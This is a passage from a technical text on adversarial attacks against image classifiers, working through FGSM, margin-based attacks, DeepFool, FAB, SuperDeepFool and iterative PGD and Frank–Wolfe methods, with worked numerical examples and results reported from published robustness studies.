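which Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write in an equivalent form. The probabilities add up to 1, so ∇z_k is equal to Σ_j p_j ∇z_k. After this substitution the terms for j = k cancel, leaving

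∇C = −Σ p_l (∇z_k − ∇z_l) = −Σ p_l g_l,

where both sums run over all rival classes l ≠ k, and g_l is the gradient of the gap between the logits of classes k and l. FGSM therefore uses a weighted sum of the gap gradients, in which each rival's weight is its current probability.

With two classes, the sum has only one term. Its weight p_l is positive and doesn't affect any signs, so FGSM and GNM under the ℓ∞ norm produce exactly the same perturbation. The formula holds for the earlier two-class sigmoid network, where the rival class has probability 0.442 and the margin gradient is (0.643, −0.697). The negative of their product is (−0.285, 0.308) up to rounding, which is the loss gradient that backpropagation gave.

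With three or more classes, FGSM and GNM can produce different perturbations. Goodfellow and colleagues observe that one perturbation usually cannot align with the weight vectors of all the classes at once. FGSM's perturbation is a compromise between the rival classes, while GNM's is directed at the runner-up.

### Three classes, two different results

In the earlier three-class example, let the logits at x be 0, −1 and −2. The gaps are then 1 and 2, as before, with gradients g_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and g_3 = (4, −3). The softmax probabilities are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090.

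GNM uses the gradient of the runner-up's gap, g_2. Both of its entries are positive, so an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3 gives η = (−0.3, −0.3). FGSM uses

∇C = −(0.245 g_2 + 0.090 g_3) = (−0.507, 0.074),

which gives η = (−0.3, 0.3). Class 3 has a much lower probability than class 2, but its gradient is large enough to determine the sign of the second entry.

| Attack | η | m_2 | m_3 | Loss | Predicted class |
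|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 | 2 | 0.41 | 1 |
| GNM | (−0.3, −0.3) | 0.58 | 1.7 | 0.56 | 1 |
| FGSM | (−0.3, 0.3) | 1.06 | −0.1 | 0.90 | 3 |

GNM closes almost half of the gap to class 2 but does not change the label. FGSM slightly widens that gap but succeeds by pushing the input into class 3. Balda and colleagues use the softmax probabilities as the scores. GNM would fail in the same way with those scores, because the gradient of the runner-up's gap would be (0.36, 0.16), which has the same signs.

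The result reverses if the two gradients stay the same but the logits are 0, −0.1 and −1 and the budget is 0.1. The GNM perturbation is then (−0.1, −0.1), which lowers m_2 from 0.1 to −0.04 and changes the label to class 2. The FGSM perturbation is (−0.1, 0.1), which leaves gaps of 0.12 and 0.3, so the label stays at class 1. FGSM still produces the higher loss, 0.97 compared with 0.90 for GNM, because it raises the probability of class 3 from 0.16 to 0.28. Class 1 remains the most probable at 0.38, so a high loss does not always mean that the classifier makes an error.

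FGSM's result also depends on the scale of the logits. If we double all three logits for every input in the first example, every label stays the same, but the softmax probabilities become more extreme. Class 3 then receives too little weight to determine any sign, so FGSM chooses (−0.3, −0.3) and fails, as GNM does. The GNM perturbation doesn't change, because doubling a gradient changes none of its signs.

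At very large scales, rounding causes a more serious problem. If the model is almost certain of class k, the probability of every other class is close to zero, and so is the loss gradient. FGSM uses only the signs of the gradient's entries, so their size would not matter in exact arithmetic. But a computer may round them to zero, which has sign zero, and FGSM then leaves those pixels unchanged. Croce and Hein found that this happened to nearly every gradient entry for one classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. The loss-based attack they ran was ineffective until they divided the logits by a constant. *Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* (2019) notes that an attack based on differences between logits avoids the problem.

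An attacker can also run GNM once for each rival class and keep the best result. If the logits are affine, this succeeds whenever FGSM does, because a successful FGSM perturbation makes some gap m_l negative within the budget, and GNM aimed at class l finds the lowest value of m_l that the budget allows. The logits of real networks are not affine, so this guarantee does not hold for them. *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019) reports cases in which attacking the overall margin works better than attacking each logit difference separately.

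On trained networks, lowering the margin gives a stronger attack on average than raising the cross-entropy, though the measurements come from attacks that repeat the gradient step many times. Croce and Hein attacked 43 models with projected gradient descent (PGD). In PGD's most successful configuration, the models still classified 54.84% of images correctly on average when the attack raised the cross-entropy, and 50.42% when it lowered the margin. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) also found the margin the most reliable single objective on average, but the cross-entropy gave the stronger attack on some models.

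### The original FGSM experiments

Goodfellow and colleagues first tested FGSM on logistic regression, for which it is exact. This model separates two classes with a single linear function w·x + b, and its loss always rises as the function's value moves towards the wrong class, so FGSM finds the most damaging perturbation in the whole ℓ∞ ball. In telling MNIST 3s from 7s, the model had an error rate of 1.6% on the original images and 99% on images altered with ε = 0.25.

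They then attacked models with ten classes. Two of these were maxout networks, in which each unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input.

| Model | Images | ε | Error rate under FGSM | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow softmax classifier | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

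Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to its answer, so the maxout networks assigned probabilities close to 1 to their wrong answers. A maxout network in the same work had an error rate of only 0.94% on unaltered MNIST digits.

The two budgets are on different scales. The MNIST budget is a quarter of the full pixel range. The CIFAR-10 budget of 0.1 is about a fifth of a standard deviation, since preprocessing gave those images a standard deviation of about 0.5.

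These figures date from 2014 and come from models that had not been trained to resist attacks, so they do not indicate how well FGSM works against later defended networks. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* cites a later test on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, in which the error rate under FGSM was between 63% and 69% for budgets from 2 to 32 brightness levels out of 255. Increasing the budget within this range therefore raised the error rate by at most 6 percentage points.

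### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute the success of such small changes to the number of inputs. For a linear score w·x with n inputs and weights whose average absolute value is a, the perturbation ε sign(w) raises the score by ε|w_i| for each input i, or εan in total. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation is ε regardless of n.

For example, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. If the weights have an average magnitude of 0.01 and every input moves by 1/255 in the direction that raises the score, each input adds about 0.00004 on average, and together they add 5.9. If each input instead moves up or down at random, the changes mostly cancel out. With weights of equal magnitude, the typical change in the score is then about 0.015, which is smaller by a factor of √n, or 388.

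Goodfellow and colleagues changed how GoogLeNet, a deep network trained on ImageNet, classified a photograph by altering each input value by 0.007. This matches the smallest step of an 8-bit image after the network converts pixel values to real numbers.

In this argument, a stays constant as n grows, but Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out that weights usually shrink as a layer gains inputs. Before training, engineers commonly draw the weights at random with a variance proportional to 1/n, which keeps the signals in the network at a steady size. A typical weight is then proportional to 1/√n, so the combined effect grows as εn/√n = ε√n. With weights of exactly 1/√n, the score changes by 28ε for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image and by 388ε for the photograph. The photograph has 192 times as many inputs, but the effect is only about 14 times as large.

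Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same growth occurs in untrained ReLU networks with many layers, whether fully connected or convolutional. With d inputs, each entry of a logit's gradient has a typical size proportional to 1/√d, regardless of how the layers are arranged. Their theorems do not cover residual networks, in which some connections skip layers.

The rise in the linearised loss grows with the input dimension d at the same rate for every ℓp norm if the budgets allow changes of similar size per pixel. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues set ε_p = ε_∞ d^(1/p), which is the ℓp norm of a perturbation that changes every pixel by ε_∞. If all d gradient entries have the same absolute value a, the linearised loss then rises by ε_∞ad under every norm.

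Training could change these proportions, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested trained networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels per side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying neighbouring pixels, and trained networks on each size. The networks had nearly the same structure and equal numbers of parameters. As image size increased, the average ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient still grew in proportion to √d and the networks became easier to attack. Their accuracy on unaltered images did not depend on the size. Training on PGD perturbations weakened the growth of the gradient norm and eventually removed it.

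The copied pixels contain no new information, so the larger images are no harder to classify. If an image's width and height are doubled, a network could average the four copies of each pixel. Each copy would then have a quarter of the original pixel's weight, and the ℓ1 norm of the gradient would stay the same. With independent random weights, the norm doubles instead. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues compare the effect of PGD training to shrinking the images back to their original size before classifying them.

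### Does the number of inputs matter in itself?

Galloway, Golubeva and colleagues (2019), in *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability*, replied that vulnerability is not inherently connected to the number of inputs. They attribute the result partly to the batch normalisation that Simon-Gabriel's group used in its networks. This technique rescales the signals inside a network to a fixed mean and variance across each batch of training examples. Their proposed remedy is weight decay, which adds a penalty on the squares of the weights during training.

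They enlarged MNIST images and trained networks with two hidden layers, then attacked them with 100 small gradient-sign steps and a total ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, measured on images rescaled to unit variance. The networks classified these percentages of the attacked images correctly:

| Image width | No batch norm, no weight decay | Batch norm only | Weight decay only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 66.7% | 22.9% | – | – |
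| 56 | 53.2% | 8.6% | 87.9% | 66.2% |
| 84 | 47.6% | 6.1% | 87.9% | 65.1% |

Batch normalisation clearly made the networks easier to attack at every size. But image size still had an effect without it, with accuracy falling from 66.7% to 47.6%. With weight decay, accuracy was nearly the same at the two larger sizes, with or without batch normalisation. The figures therefore support weight decay as a remedy more strongly than they support batch normalisation as the cause. However, at a width of 84, weight decay lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 98.27% to 96.99% in the network without batch normalisation.

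Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also found that strong regularisation removes the growth, so the two groups disagree less than it first appears. Both groups' experiments suggest that standard training without enough regularisation produces larger total gradients on larger images, and that other ways of training can prevent this. Galloway and colleagues used MNIST digits in this experiment and tuned the strength of the weight decay separately for each image size, so weight decay may need more care on photographs.

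Later theory supports the √d growth for networks with random weights. For a linear function w·x whose weight vector has a random direction, |w·x| is typically about ‖w‖₂‖x‖₂/√d, so the distance from x to the nearest point where the function changes sign, |w·x|/‖w‖₂, is about ‖x‖₂/√d. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves a bound of the same order for most random ReLU networks in which each layer is smaller than the one before. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extend it to a wide range of layer sizes, provided that the number of layers stays fixed as d grows. These networks are almost linear near a typical input, so a single step along the gradient changes the sign of the output with high probability.

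This result depends on the number of layers. Bartlett and colleagues show that a random network whose depth grows fast enough with d computes a nearly constant function, so an attacker has no sign change to find. They leave open whether networks remain almost linear after training.

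## The smallest perturbation that changes the class, and DeepFool

To measure how far an image lies from the nearest error, an attacker solves the minimum-norm problem instead of using a fixed budget:

minimise ‖η‖_p subject to m(0) + g·η ≤ 0.

### One flat boundary

With two classes and affine scores, the boundary between the classes is flat, and the smallest perturbation that reaches it has size r = m(0)/‖g‖_q, the critical budget.

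GNM with a budget of r lowers the margin by exactly m(0), so putting r in place of ε in its formula gives the solution:

η_i = −(m(0) / ‖g‖_q^q) sign(g_i) |g_i|^(q−1).

The solutions have the same directions as for GNM and differ only in length. The ℓ2 solution is −m(0)g/‖g‖₂², the perpendicular from x to the boundary. Each coordinate step in the ℓ∞ solution has size m(0)/‖g‖₁, and the single coordinate step in the ℓ1 solution has size m(0)/‖g‖_∞.

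The exponent in the denominator is easy to get wrong, and substituting the solution into the constraint is a quick way to check it. Multiplying each η_i by g_i and adding up gives

g·η = −(m(0) / ‖g‖_q^q) Σ |g_i|^q = −m(0),

because the sum is equal to ‖g‖_q^q. The linearised margin is then exactly zero.

In their second paper of 2018, Balda and colleagues print the formula with ‖g‖_q^(q−1) in the denominator, and Balda Cañizares repeats it in the thesis a year later. With that exponent, the perturbation lowers the margin by m(0)‖g‖_q, which is correct only if the gradient has norm 1. If the norm is smaller, the perturbation is too small to satisfy the constraint. In the earlier two-input sigmoid network, the margin is 0.231 and its gradient has an ℓ2 norm of 0.948, so the printed formula leaves a linearised margin of 0.012 and the label does not change. If the norm is larger than 1, the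 perturbation is larger than necessary. For a margin of 2 and a gradient of (4, −3), the printed formula gives an ℓ2 length of 2, five times the correct 0.4.

Doubling every score also reveals the mistake. It changes no label, so it cannot change the distance to a boundary. The correct formula gives the same perturbation as before, but the printed one doubles it.

The exponent q − 1 is correct in the GNM formula, where ε is already a length. The printed formula results from replacing ε with m(0) instead of m(0)/‖g‖_q. The error does not affect the attack that Balda and colleagues propose, because that attack uses the GNM formula.

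### The nearest of several boundaries

With more than two classes, the attacker computes the distance to each linearised boundary,

m_l(0) / ‖g_l‖_q,

and chooses the class with the smallest one, as Hein and Andriushchenko do for linear classifiers. The three-class example has gaps of 1 and 2 with gradients g_2 = (0.6, 0.8) and g_3 = (4, −3), which gives these distances:

| Norm | Distance to class 2 | Distance to class 3 | Smallest perturbation |
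|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 | 1.0 | 0.4 | (−0.32, 0.24) |
| ℓ∞ | 0.714 | 0.286 | (−0.286, 0.286) |
| ℓ1 | 1.25 | 0.5 | (−0.5, 0) |

Class 3 is nearer than the runner-up, class 2, in every norm. An attacker who linearised only the overall margin would aim at class 2 and get the ℓ2 perturbation (−0.6, −0.8), which is two and a half times as long as necessary.

The choice of norm can also change which class is nearest. Suppose two rival classes both have a gap of 1, with gradients (3, 3) and (4, 0). Under the ℓ∞ norm the distances are 1/6 and 1/4, so the class with gradient (3, 3) is nearer. Under the ℓ1 norm they are 1/3 and 1/4, so the other class is nearer. The order changes because the ℓ∞ norm measures only the largest change to any input, so an attacker can change both inputs without increasing the norm, whereas the ℓ1 norm adds the changes together, which favors a gradient with one steep input.

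### DeepFool step by step

The scores of a real network are curved, so a perturbation that reaches the linearised boundary may stop short of the true one or go past it. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, deal with this by linearising again at each new point. In the notation used here, their algorithm for the ℓ2 norm runs as follows:

1. Start at x₀ = x and record the predicted class k.
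2. At the current point x_i, compute the gap m_l and its gradient g_l for every class l other than k.
3. Choose the class with the smallest distance m_l/‖g_l‖₂.
4. Take the shortest step to that linearised boundary: x_{i+1} = x_i − m_l g_l/‖g_l‖₂².
5. If the classifier still assigns class k to x_{i+1}, go back to line 2. Otherwise stop.
6. Add up all the steps and multiply the total by 1.02.

For other norms, only lines 3 and 4 change. Line 3 divides by ‖g_l‖_q, and line 4 uses the general formula for the smallest perturbation, which Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues give with the correct exponent.

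Line 2 takes most of the computation, because each class has its own gradient. The CleverHans library lets the user limit the number of classes to test, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*. The class selected in line 3 may change each round, so the attacker cannot decide in advance which wrong label the image will get. CleverHans therefore offers DeepFool only as an untargeted attack.

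With two classes, DeepFool is a form of Newton's method for finding where a function equals zero. For a function of one variable, Newton's method moves to the point where the tangent reaches zero, then repeats the step from there. An image has many pixels but m = 0 is a single equation, so many points satisfy the linearised version. DeepFool moves to the one closest to the current point.

Newton steps can approach the boundary without crossing it, so line 6 lengthens the perturbation by 2%. For affine scores, the first step lands exactly on the boundary, where two classes have equal scores. In the three-class example, lengthening (−0.32, 0.24) by 2% changes the gap to class 3 from 0 to −0.04, and the label changes. CleverHans also limits the number of rounds and stops the attack when its steps become very small.

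In the sigmoid network, the first DeepFool step is (−0.165, 0.179). This step changes the label, so the algorithm stops after one round with a perturbation of length 0.244, or 0.249 with the extra 2%. The network's two scores are equal wherever the second input exceeds the first by 1/3. The smallest perturbation that moves (1, 1) to this boundary is (−1/6, 1/6), with length 0.236. DeepFool's final perturbation is thus about 5% too long, partly because it adds the 2% even though the step has already crossed the boundary.

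### The original DeepFool experiments

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues compared DeepFool with FGSM and with the L-BFGS search of Szegedy's group. They tested six networks, including Network in Network (NIN), a convolutional network with small networks between its layers. The table gives the average ratio of the perturbation's ℓ2 length to the image's, then the time needed per image.

| Network | Images | DeepFool | FGSM | L-BFGS |
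|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet | MNIST | 0.20, 110 ms | 1.0, 20 ms | 0.25, over 4 s |
| Fully connected | MNIST | 0.11, 50 ms | 0.39, 10 ms | 0.12, over 2 s |
| NIN | CIFAR-10 | 0.023, 1,100 ms | 0.12, 180 ms | 0.024, over 50 s |
| LeNet | CIFAR-10 | 0.030, 220 ms | 0.13, 50 ms | 0.039, over 7 s |
| CaffeNet | ImageNet | 0.0027, 510 ms | 0.035, 50 ms | – |
| GoogLeNet | ImageNet | 0.0019, 800 ms | 0.047, 80 ms | – |

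DeepFool usually needed fewer than three rounds. It was far faster than the L-BFGS search and found slightly smaller perturbations, even though it does not search over a penalty constant. On GoogLeNet, its average perturbation was about 1/500 of the Euclidean length of the image. The times were measured on a 2015 laptop, with a graphics card of the same period for the ImageNet networks, and all the networks had only ordinary training.

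The comparison with FGSM is less fair, because FGSM changes every pixel by the same amount, which adds ℓ2 length even where a pixel hardly affects the scores. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also used one FGSM perturbation size for all images, the smallest that caused errors on 90% of them, while DeepFool could stop at a different size for each image. When they used the ℓ∞ version of DeepFool and measured the ℓ∞ norm, the FGSM perturbations were between 1.9 and 3 times as large, compared with 3.5 to 25 times in the table. Part of the remaining difference comes from using one FGSM size for all images.

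The size of the perturbations also mattered when the group used them for training. They trained the MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks for five more passes through the data, using only perturbed images. After training on DeepFool's images, the average perturbation needed to change a label grew by about 50% for the MNIST networks and 40% for NIN, but with FGSM's images it sometimes shrank. LeNet's error rate on unaltered MNIST digits fell from 1% to 0.8% after training on DeepFool's images but rose to 4.4% with FGSM's.

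Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues suspected that FGSM's perturbations were too large, since a big enough change can turn one digit into another. They tested this by multiplying DeepFool's perturbations by 2 and 3 before training on them, and robustness fell as the perturbations grew. This supports their explanation, but they measured robustness with DeepFool itself, so a network might have learned to resist that attack without moving its boundaries as far away as the measurements indicate.

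### Why reaching the boundary is not enough

The attacker wants the shortest path from the original image to the true boundary. Each DeepFool step instead takes the shortest path from the current point to the linearised boundary, and the algorithm never measures the distance back to the original image. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues acknowledge that the method is greedy and does not guarantee the smallest perturbation.

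A margin with a curved boundary shows how large the difference can be:

m(η) = 1 − η₁ − η₁η₂.

The gradient at η = 0 is (−1, 0), so DeepFool moves along the first input only. It reaches (1, 0), where the margin is exactly zero. This perturbation has length 1, but the boundary point (0.724, 0.380) is only 0.818 from the start. DeepFool misses this closer point because it linearizes the margin at η = 0, where changing the second input alone has no effect. At (1, 0) the gradient is (−1, −1), so both inputs affect the margin equally there.

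The gradient at the end of a perturbation can therefore show that the perturbation is not the shortest in the ℓ2 norm. If the boundary is smooth, the shortest perturbation meets it at a right angle, so it is parallel to the gradient at that point. If it met the boundary at a slant, the attacker could shorten it by sliding the end point along the boundary. In the example, the perturbation (1, 0) and the gradient (−1, −1) lie on lines 45 degrees apart, so (1, 0) is not the shortest perturbation.

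Abdollahpoorrostam, Abroshan and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2023), in *SuperDeepFool*, measured how far DeepFool's perturbations are from passing this test by computing the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and the gradient at its end. The cosine is 1 when the two are parallel. On CIFAR-10 it averaged 0.89 for LeNet, a small network, but only 0.14 for ResNet-18 and 0.21 for a wide residual network. A cosine of 0.14 corresponds to an angle of 82 degrees, so the perturbations on the larger networks were nearly perpendicular to the gradient. The network's curvature between the original image and the boundary evidently mattered much more here than in the small networks of the early experiments.

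DeepFool's perturbations also extended past the decision boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues gradually shortened its perturbations of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and found that the share of changed labels dropped sharply only at about 90% of the original length. If each perturbation had ended on the boundary, even a slight shortening would have restored the original label. Shortening the perturbations removes the excess with little computation, but it cannot correct their direction.

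### Fast Adaptive Boundary

*Minimally distorted Adversarial Examples with a Fast Adaptive Boundary Attack* describes Croce and Hein's Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB), which they designed to keep the search near the original image. FAB uses the same linearised boundaries and nearest-class rule as DeepFool. One difference is that FAB accounts for the limits on pixel values when it computes each step, whereas DeepFool computes the step without them and then clips the result.

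Suppose that the two inputs in the three-class example are pixels with values 0.5 and 0.9, so the second can rise by at most 0.1. Clipping DeepFool's ℓ2 step gives (−0.32, 0.1), which leaves a gap of 0.42 to class 3, so DeepFool would need at least one more round. The smallest perturbation within the limits is (−0.425, 0.1), which closes the gap by lowering the first pixel further to compensate for the limit on the second.

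The more important difference is a pull towards the original image. In each round, FAB computes the point on the linearised boundary closest to the current point x_i, and the point on the same boundary closest to the original image x. The next point is a weighted average of the two:

x_{i+1} = (1 − α) P(x_i) + α P(x),

where P gives the closest point on the linearised boundary within the pixel limits. Both points lie on that boundary, so their average does too. If d_i and d are the distances from x_i and x to the linearised boundary, the weight is

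α = d_i / (d_i + d),

with a maximum of 0.1 in the MNIST and CIFAR-10 experiments. The pull is weak when x_i is already close to the boundary. The linear approximation is reliable near x_i, and a large move towards P(x) could leave the region where it holds.

FAB also lengthens each step, by 5% in those experiments, to make it more likely to cross the boundary. DeepFool stops when the label first changes, but FAB continues. Each time the label changes, FAB saves the perturbation if it is the smallest so far, then moves 10% of the way back to the original image and continues from there.

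In the curved example, FAB's first step goes to (1.05, 0), in the same direction as DeepFool's. The label has changed, so FAB moves back to (0.945, 0) and linearises the margin again. The gradient there is (−1, −0.945), so increasing the second input now also lowers the margin. The next step would reach (0.976, 0.029) without the pull, but the pull brings it to (0.954, 0.055), where the label changes at a length of 0.955. Further rounds can follow the boundary towards the closest point.

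After the last round, FAB searches briefly along the straight line between the original image and the best adversarial example. It treats the gap between the two classes as linear along this line, calculates where the gap should be zero, and repeats this three times. Each repetition takes only one forward pass.

To compare attacks, Croce and Hein used robust accuracy, the share of images that a model still classifies correctly when the attack may use perturbations up to a given size. A lower figure means a stronger attack. They averaged it over six MNIST and CIFAR-10 models and five sizes for each model:

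| Attack | ℓ∞ norm | ℓ2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 58.8% | 56.1% |
| FAB, 10 starts | 46.2% | 36.4% |
| FAB, 100 starts | 45.5% | 35.6% |

In the worst ℓ2 case, DeepFool's figure was 91.4 percentage points higher than that of the strongest attack in the comparison. Someone who tested that model only with DeepFool would have wrongly considered it robust. Croce and Hein also tested the new parts by adding them one at a time to the attack, using an MNIST model trained to resist ℓ∞ attacks. The pull alone made the attack stronger than DeepFool, and both the backward step and the repeated starts improved it further.

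Like DeepFool's step, FAB's step does not depend on the scale of the scores, so it avoids the rounding problem that can stop attacks on the cross-entropy. Croce and Hein demonstrated this on a CIFAR-10 network that another group had proposed as a defence. PGD on the cross-entropy left the network with a robust accuracy of 90.2%. After they divided the scores by a million, the same attack left 12.9%, or 2.5% with a larger step. FAB left 0.3% without rescaling.

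FAB's better results take more computation. Each round needs two forward passes and one backward pass, and the attack runs for a fixed number of rounds instead of stopping at the first error. With 10 starts, 1,000 MNIST images took 161 seconds, and 1,000 CIFAR-10 images took about 20 minutes. But one run gives the robust accuracy at every perturbation size, because it yields a distance for each image, while an attack with a fixed budget needs a separate run for each size.

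The standard form of FAB needs the gradients of all class scores in every round, which takes a lot of time and memory with ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Croce and Hein therefore added a version that targets one rival class throughout each run, starting with the runner-up and moving to lower-scoring classes in later runs. This version was almost always stronger than the standard one on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, but weaker on MNIST. The class with the nearest linearised boundary is thus not always the best target in a nonlinear network, although it is when the scores are affine.

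### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool keeps DeepFool's steps and adds a correction to the direction. Let η be the perturbation so far and g the gradient of the gap at x + η. The correction replaces η with its projection onto the direction of g:

η ← (η·g / ‖g‖₂²) g.

The result is parallel to g and never longer than η. It usually falls short of the boundary, so the attack runs DeepFool again from the corrected point.

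In the curved example, DeepFool first reaches (1, 0), where the gradient is (−1, −1). The projection is (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is 0.25. A DeepFool step from there reaches (0.65, 0.55) and changes the label with a perturbation of length 0.851. One more correction and one more step reduce the length to 0.823, less than 1% above the minimum of 0.818.

Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tried several ways of alternating between the two kinds of step on CIFAR-10:

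| Steps in each round | Median ℓ2 length | Gradient computations |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool alone | 0.15 | 14 |
| 1 DeepFool step, 1 projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| 1 DeepFool step, 3 projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| 3 DeepFool steps, 1 projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| DeepFool until the label changes, 1 projection | 0.10 | 32 |

Repeating the projection made the result worse, because each projection shortens the perturbation and can move the point back from the boundary. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that projections alone either converge to a perturbation parallel to the gradient or shrink it to zero. They therefore chose the version in the last row, which reduces the median length by a third but takes a little more than twice the computation.

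This version raised the average cosine from 0.14 to 0.72 for ResNet-18 and from 0.21 to 0.80 for the wide residual network. These are large improvements, but a cosine of 0.72 is still an angle of 44 degrees. The perturbations also became much shorter. The next table gives median ℓ2 lengths, with the number of gradient computations per image in brackets:

| Model | DeepFool | FAB | SuperDeepFool |
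|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 0.26 (14) | 0.11 (100) | 0.09 (25) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 0.31 (23) | 0.10 (900) | 0.09 (37) |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 trained to resist attacks | 1.36 (34) | 0.81 (900) | 0.80 (49) |
| MNIST, network trained to resist attacks | 5.31 (43) | 3.34 (10,000) | 1.37 (52) |

On the ordinary ResNet-50, DeepFool's median perturbation was more than three times as long as SuperDeepFool's, so measuring the network's robustness with DeepFool would have greatly overstated it. FAB's perturbations were nearly as short as SuperDeepFool's on three of the four models, where the two methods differed mainly in computation. On the MNIST model, the ALMA attack found a median length of 1.26 with 1,000 gradient computations, so SuperDeepFool's result was not the minimum either.

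Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues, who developed SuperDeepFool, reported these figures for the ℓ2 norm. The right-angle test applies only to that norm, since the shortest ℓ∞ perturbation usually follows the signs of the gradient instead of the gradient itself. The group also describes an ℓ∞ version of SuperDeepFool but leaves its full evaluation to later work.

In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019) had earlier used a similar approach, a boundary projection attack that reaches the boundary quickly and then moves along it while reducing the size of the perturbation. They argue that researchers should judge attacks by speed as well as perturbation size, because an iterative attack can always find a better solution given more time, and adversarial training requires fast attacks.

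### Boundaries that pass both tests

A perturbation can end on the boundary, meet it at a right angle and still not be the shortest. Take the margin

m(η) = 1 − η₁ − 2η₂².

DeepFool moves from η = 0 to (1, 0), on the boundary. The gradient there is (−1, 0), parallel to the perturbation, so SuperDeepFool's projection changes nothing. But the boundary also passes through two closer points, (0.25, 0.612) and (0.25, −0.612), which are 0.661 from the original point. The second component of the gradient is zero everywhere on the line from the original point to (1, 0), so a method that starts on this line and follows gradients never leaves it.

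FAB has the same difficulty on its first run. Its later runs start from random points around the original image, half as far from it as the best perturbation found so far. Almost all of these points have a non-zero gradient for the second input, so the attack can move towards one of the closer parts of the boundary. Each new start requires another full run. On MNIST, going from 10 starts to 100 increased the time for 1,000 images from 161 to 1,613 seconds. The same increase in starts lowered the average robust accuracy over the MNIST and CIFAR-10 models by less than one percentage point in both the ℓ∞ and ℓ2 tests.

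## Repeating the linear step

DeepFool accounts for a network's curvature by linearising again after every step. An attacker with a fixed budget can do the same by splitting the single step of FGSM or GNM into several smaller ones and computing a new gradient before each.

Suppose the margin is

m(η) = 0.5 − η₁ − 0.3η₂ + 2η₁η₂

and the ℓ∞ budget is 0.4. The gradient at η is (−1 + 2η₂, −0.3 + 2η₁), which is (−1, −0.3) at the start, so GNM raises both inputs by 0.4. The linearised margin is then −0.02, but the true margin is 0.30, because the product term adds 0.32.

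With two steps of 0.2, the attacker first moves to (0.2, 0.2), where the gradient is (−0.6, 0.1). The second entry has changed sign, so raising the second input further would raise the margin. The next step raises the first input and lowers the second, reaching (0.4, 0), where the margin is 0.10.

The new gradient made the attack much stronger, but the label still has not changed. The lowest margin within the budget is −0.10, at (0.4, −0.4). Each step solves a convex problem exactly, but the true margin is not convex, so the steps are not guaranteed to reach its lowest point. Balda and colleagues therefore warn that iterative attacks may have convergence problems.

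### Three update rules

Balda and colleagues propose an iterative version of GNM that takes T steps of size ε/T. Each step solves the GNM problem with the gradient at the current perturbation, and the attack adds up the results. By the triangle inequality, the sum of T vectors of norm ε/T has a norm of at most ε, so the perturbation stays within the budget. The printed pseudocode mistakenly returns the perturbation from before the last step, so with T = 1 it would return no perturbation. The accompanying text correctly describes the sum of all T steps.

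Under this rule and the ℓ∞ norm, an input can reach the edge of its range only if all T steps move it in the same direction. One step in the wrong direction leaves it two steps short of the edge, because another step has to undo it. In the example, the second input rises until the first has passed 0.15, and then falls. However many steps the attacker takes, the second input ends no lower than −0.1 and the margin no lower than 0.05, so the iterative GNM never finds the adversarial perturbation.

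Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, introduced a rule that allows more movement. Their basic iterative method repeats FGSM with a small step size α and clips the result after each step. Applied to the margin, it is

η_{t+1} = Π(η_t − α sign(g_t)),

where g_t is the gradient at η_t and Π moves each entry back to the range from −ε to ε. Kurakin and colleagues used steps of one brightness level out of 255 and took min(ε + 4, 1.25ε) of them. For a budget of 16 levels this gives 20 steps, so a pixel can move the wrong way twice and still reach the edge.

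PGD uses the same update. Chen, Zhou and colleagues point out in *A Frank-Wolfe Framework for Efficient and Effective Adversarial Attacks* (2018) that the attack follows the signs of the gradient, whereas projected gradient descent in the optimisation literature follows the gradient itself. Each PGD step therefore solves a small GNM problem with an ℓ∞ budget of α around the current point, then projects the result. The projection is simple for ℓ∞, and also for ℓ2, where it shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε. The ℓ1 projection has no closed formula, so the attacker has to run a separate algorithm at every step.

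Chen and colleagues avoid the projection with the Frank–Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for optimising within a convex region. Each step finds the point v_t of the whole norm ball with the lowest linearised margin, using the GNM formula with the full budget, and moves part of the way there:

η_{t+1} = (1 − γ_t)η_t + γ_t v_t, with γ_t between 0 and 1.

Both points lie in the ball, which is convex, so their weighted average lies in it too. A single step with γ = 1 is FGSM if the objective is the training loss. A common choice is γ_t = 2/(t + 2), counting from t = 0, which starts with a full step and then moves a smaller fraction of the way each time.

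The next table applies four steps of each rule to the example. Each cell gives the perturbation and then the true margin.

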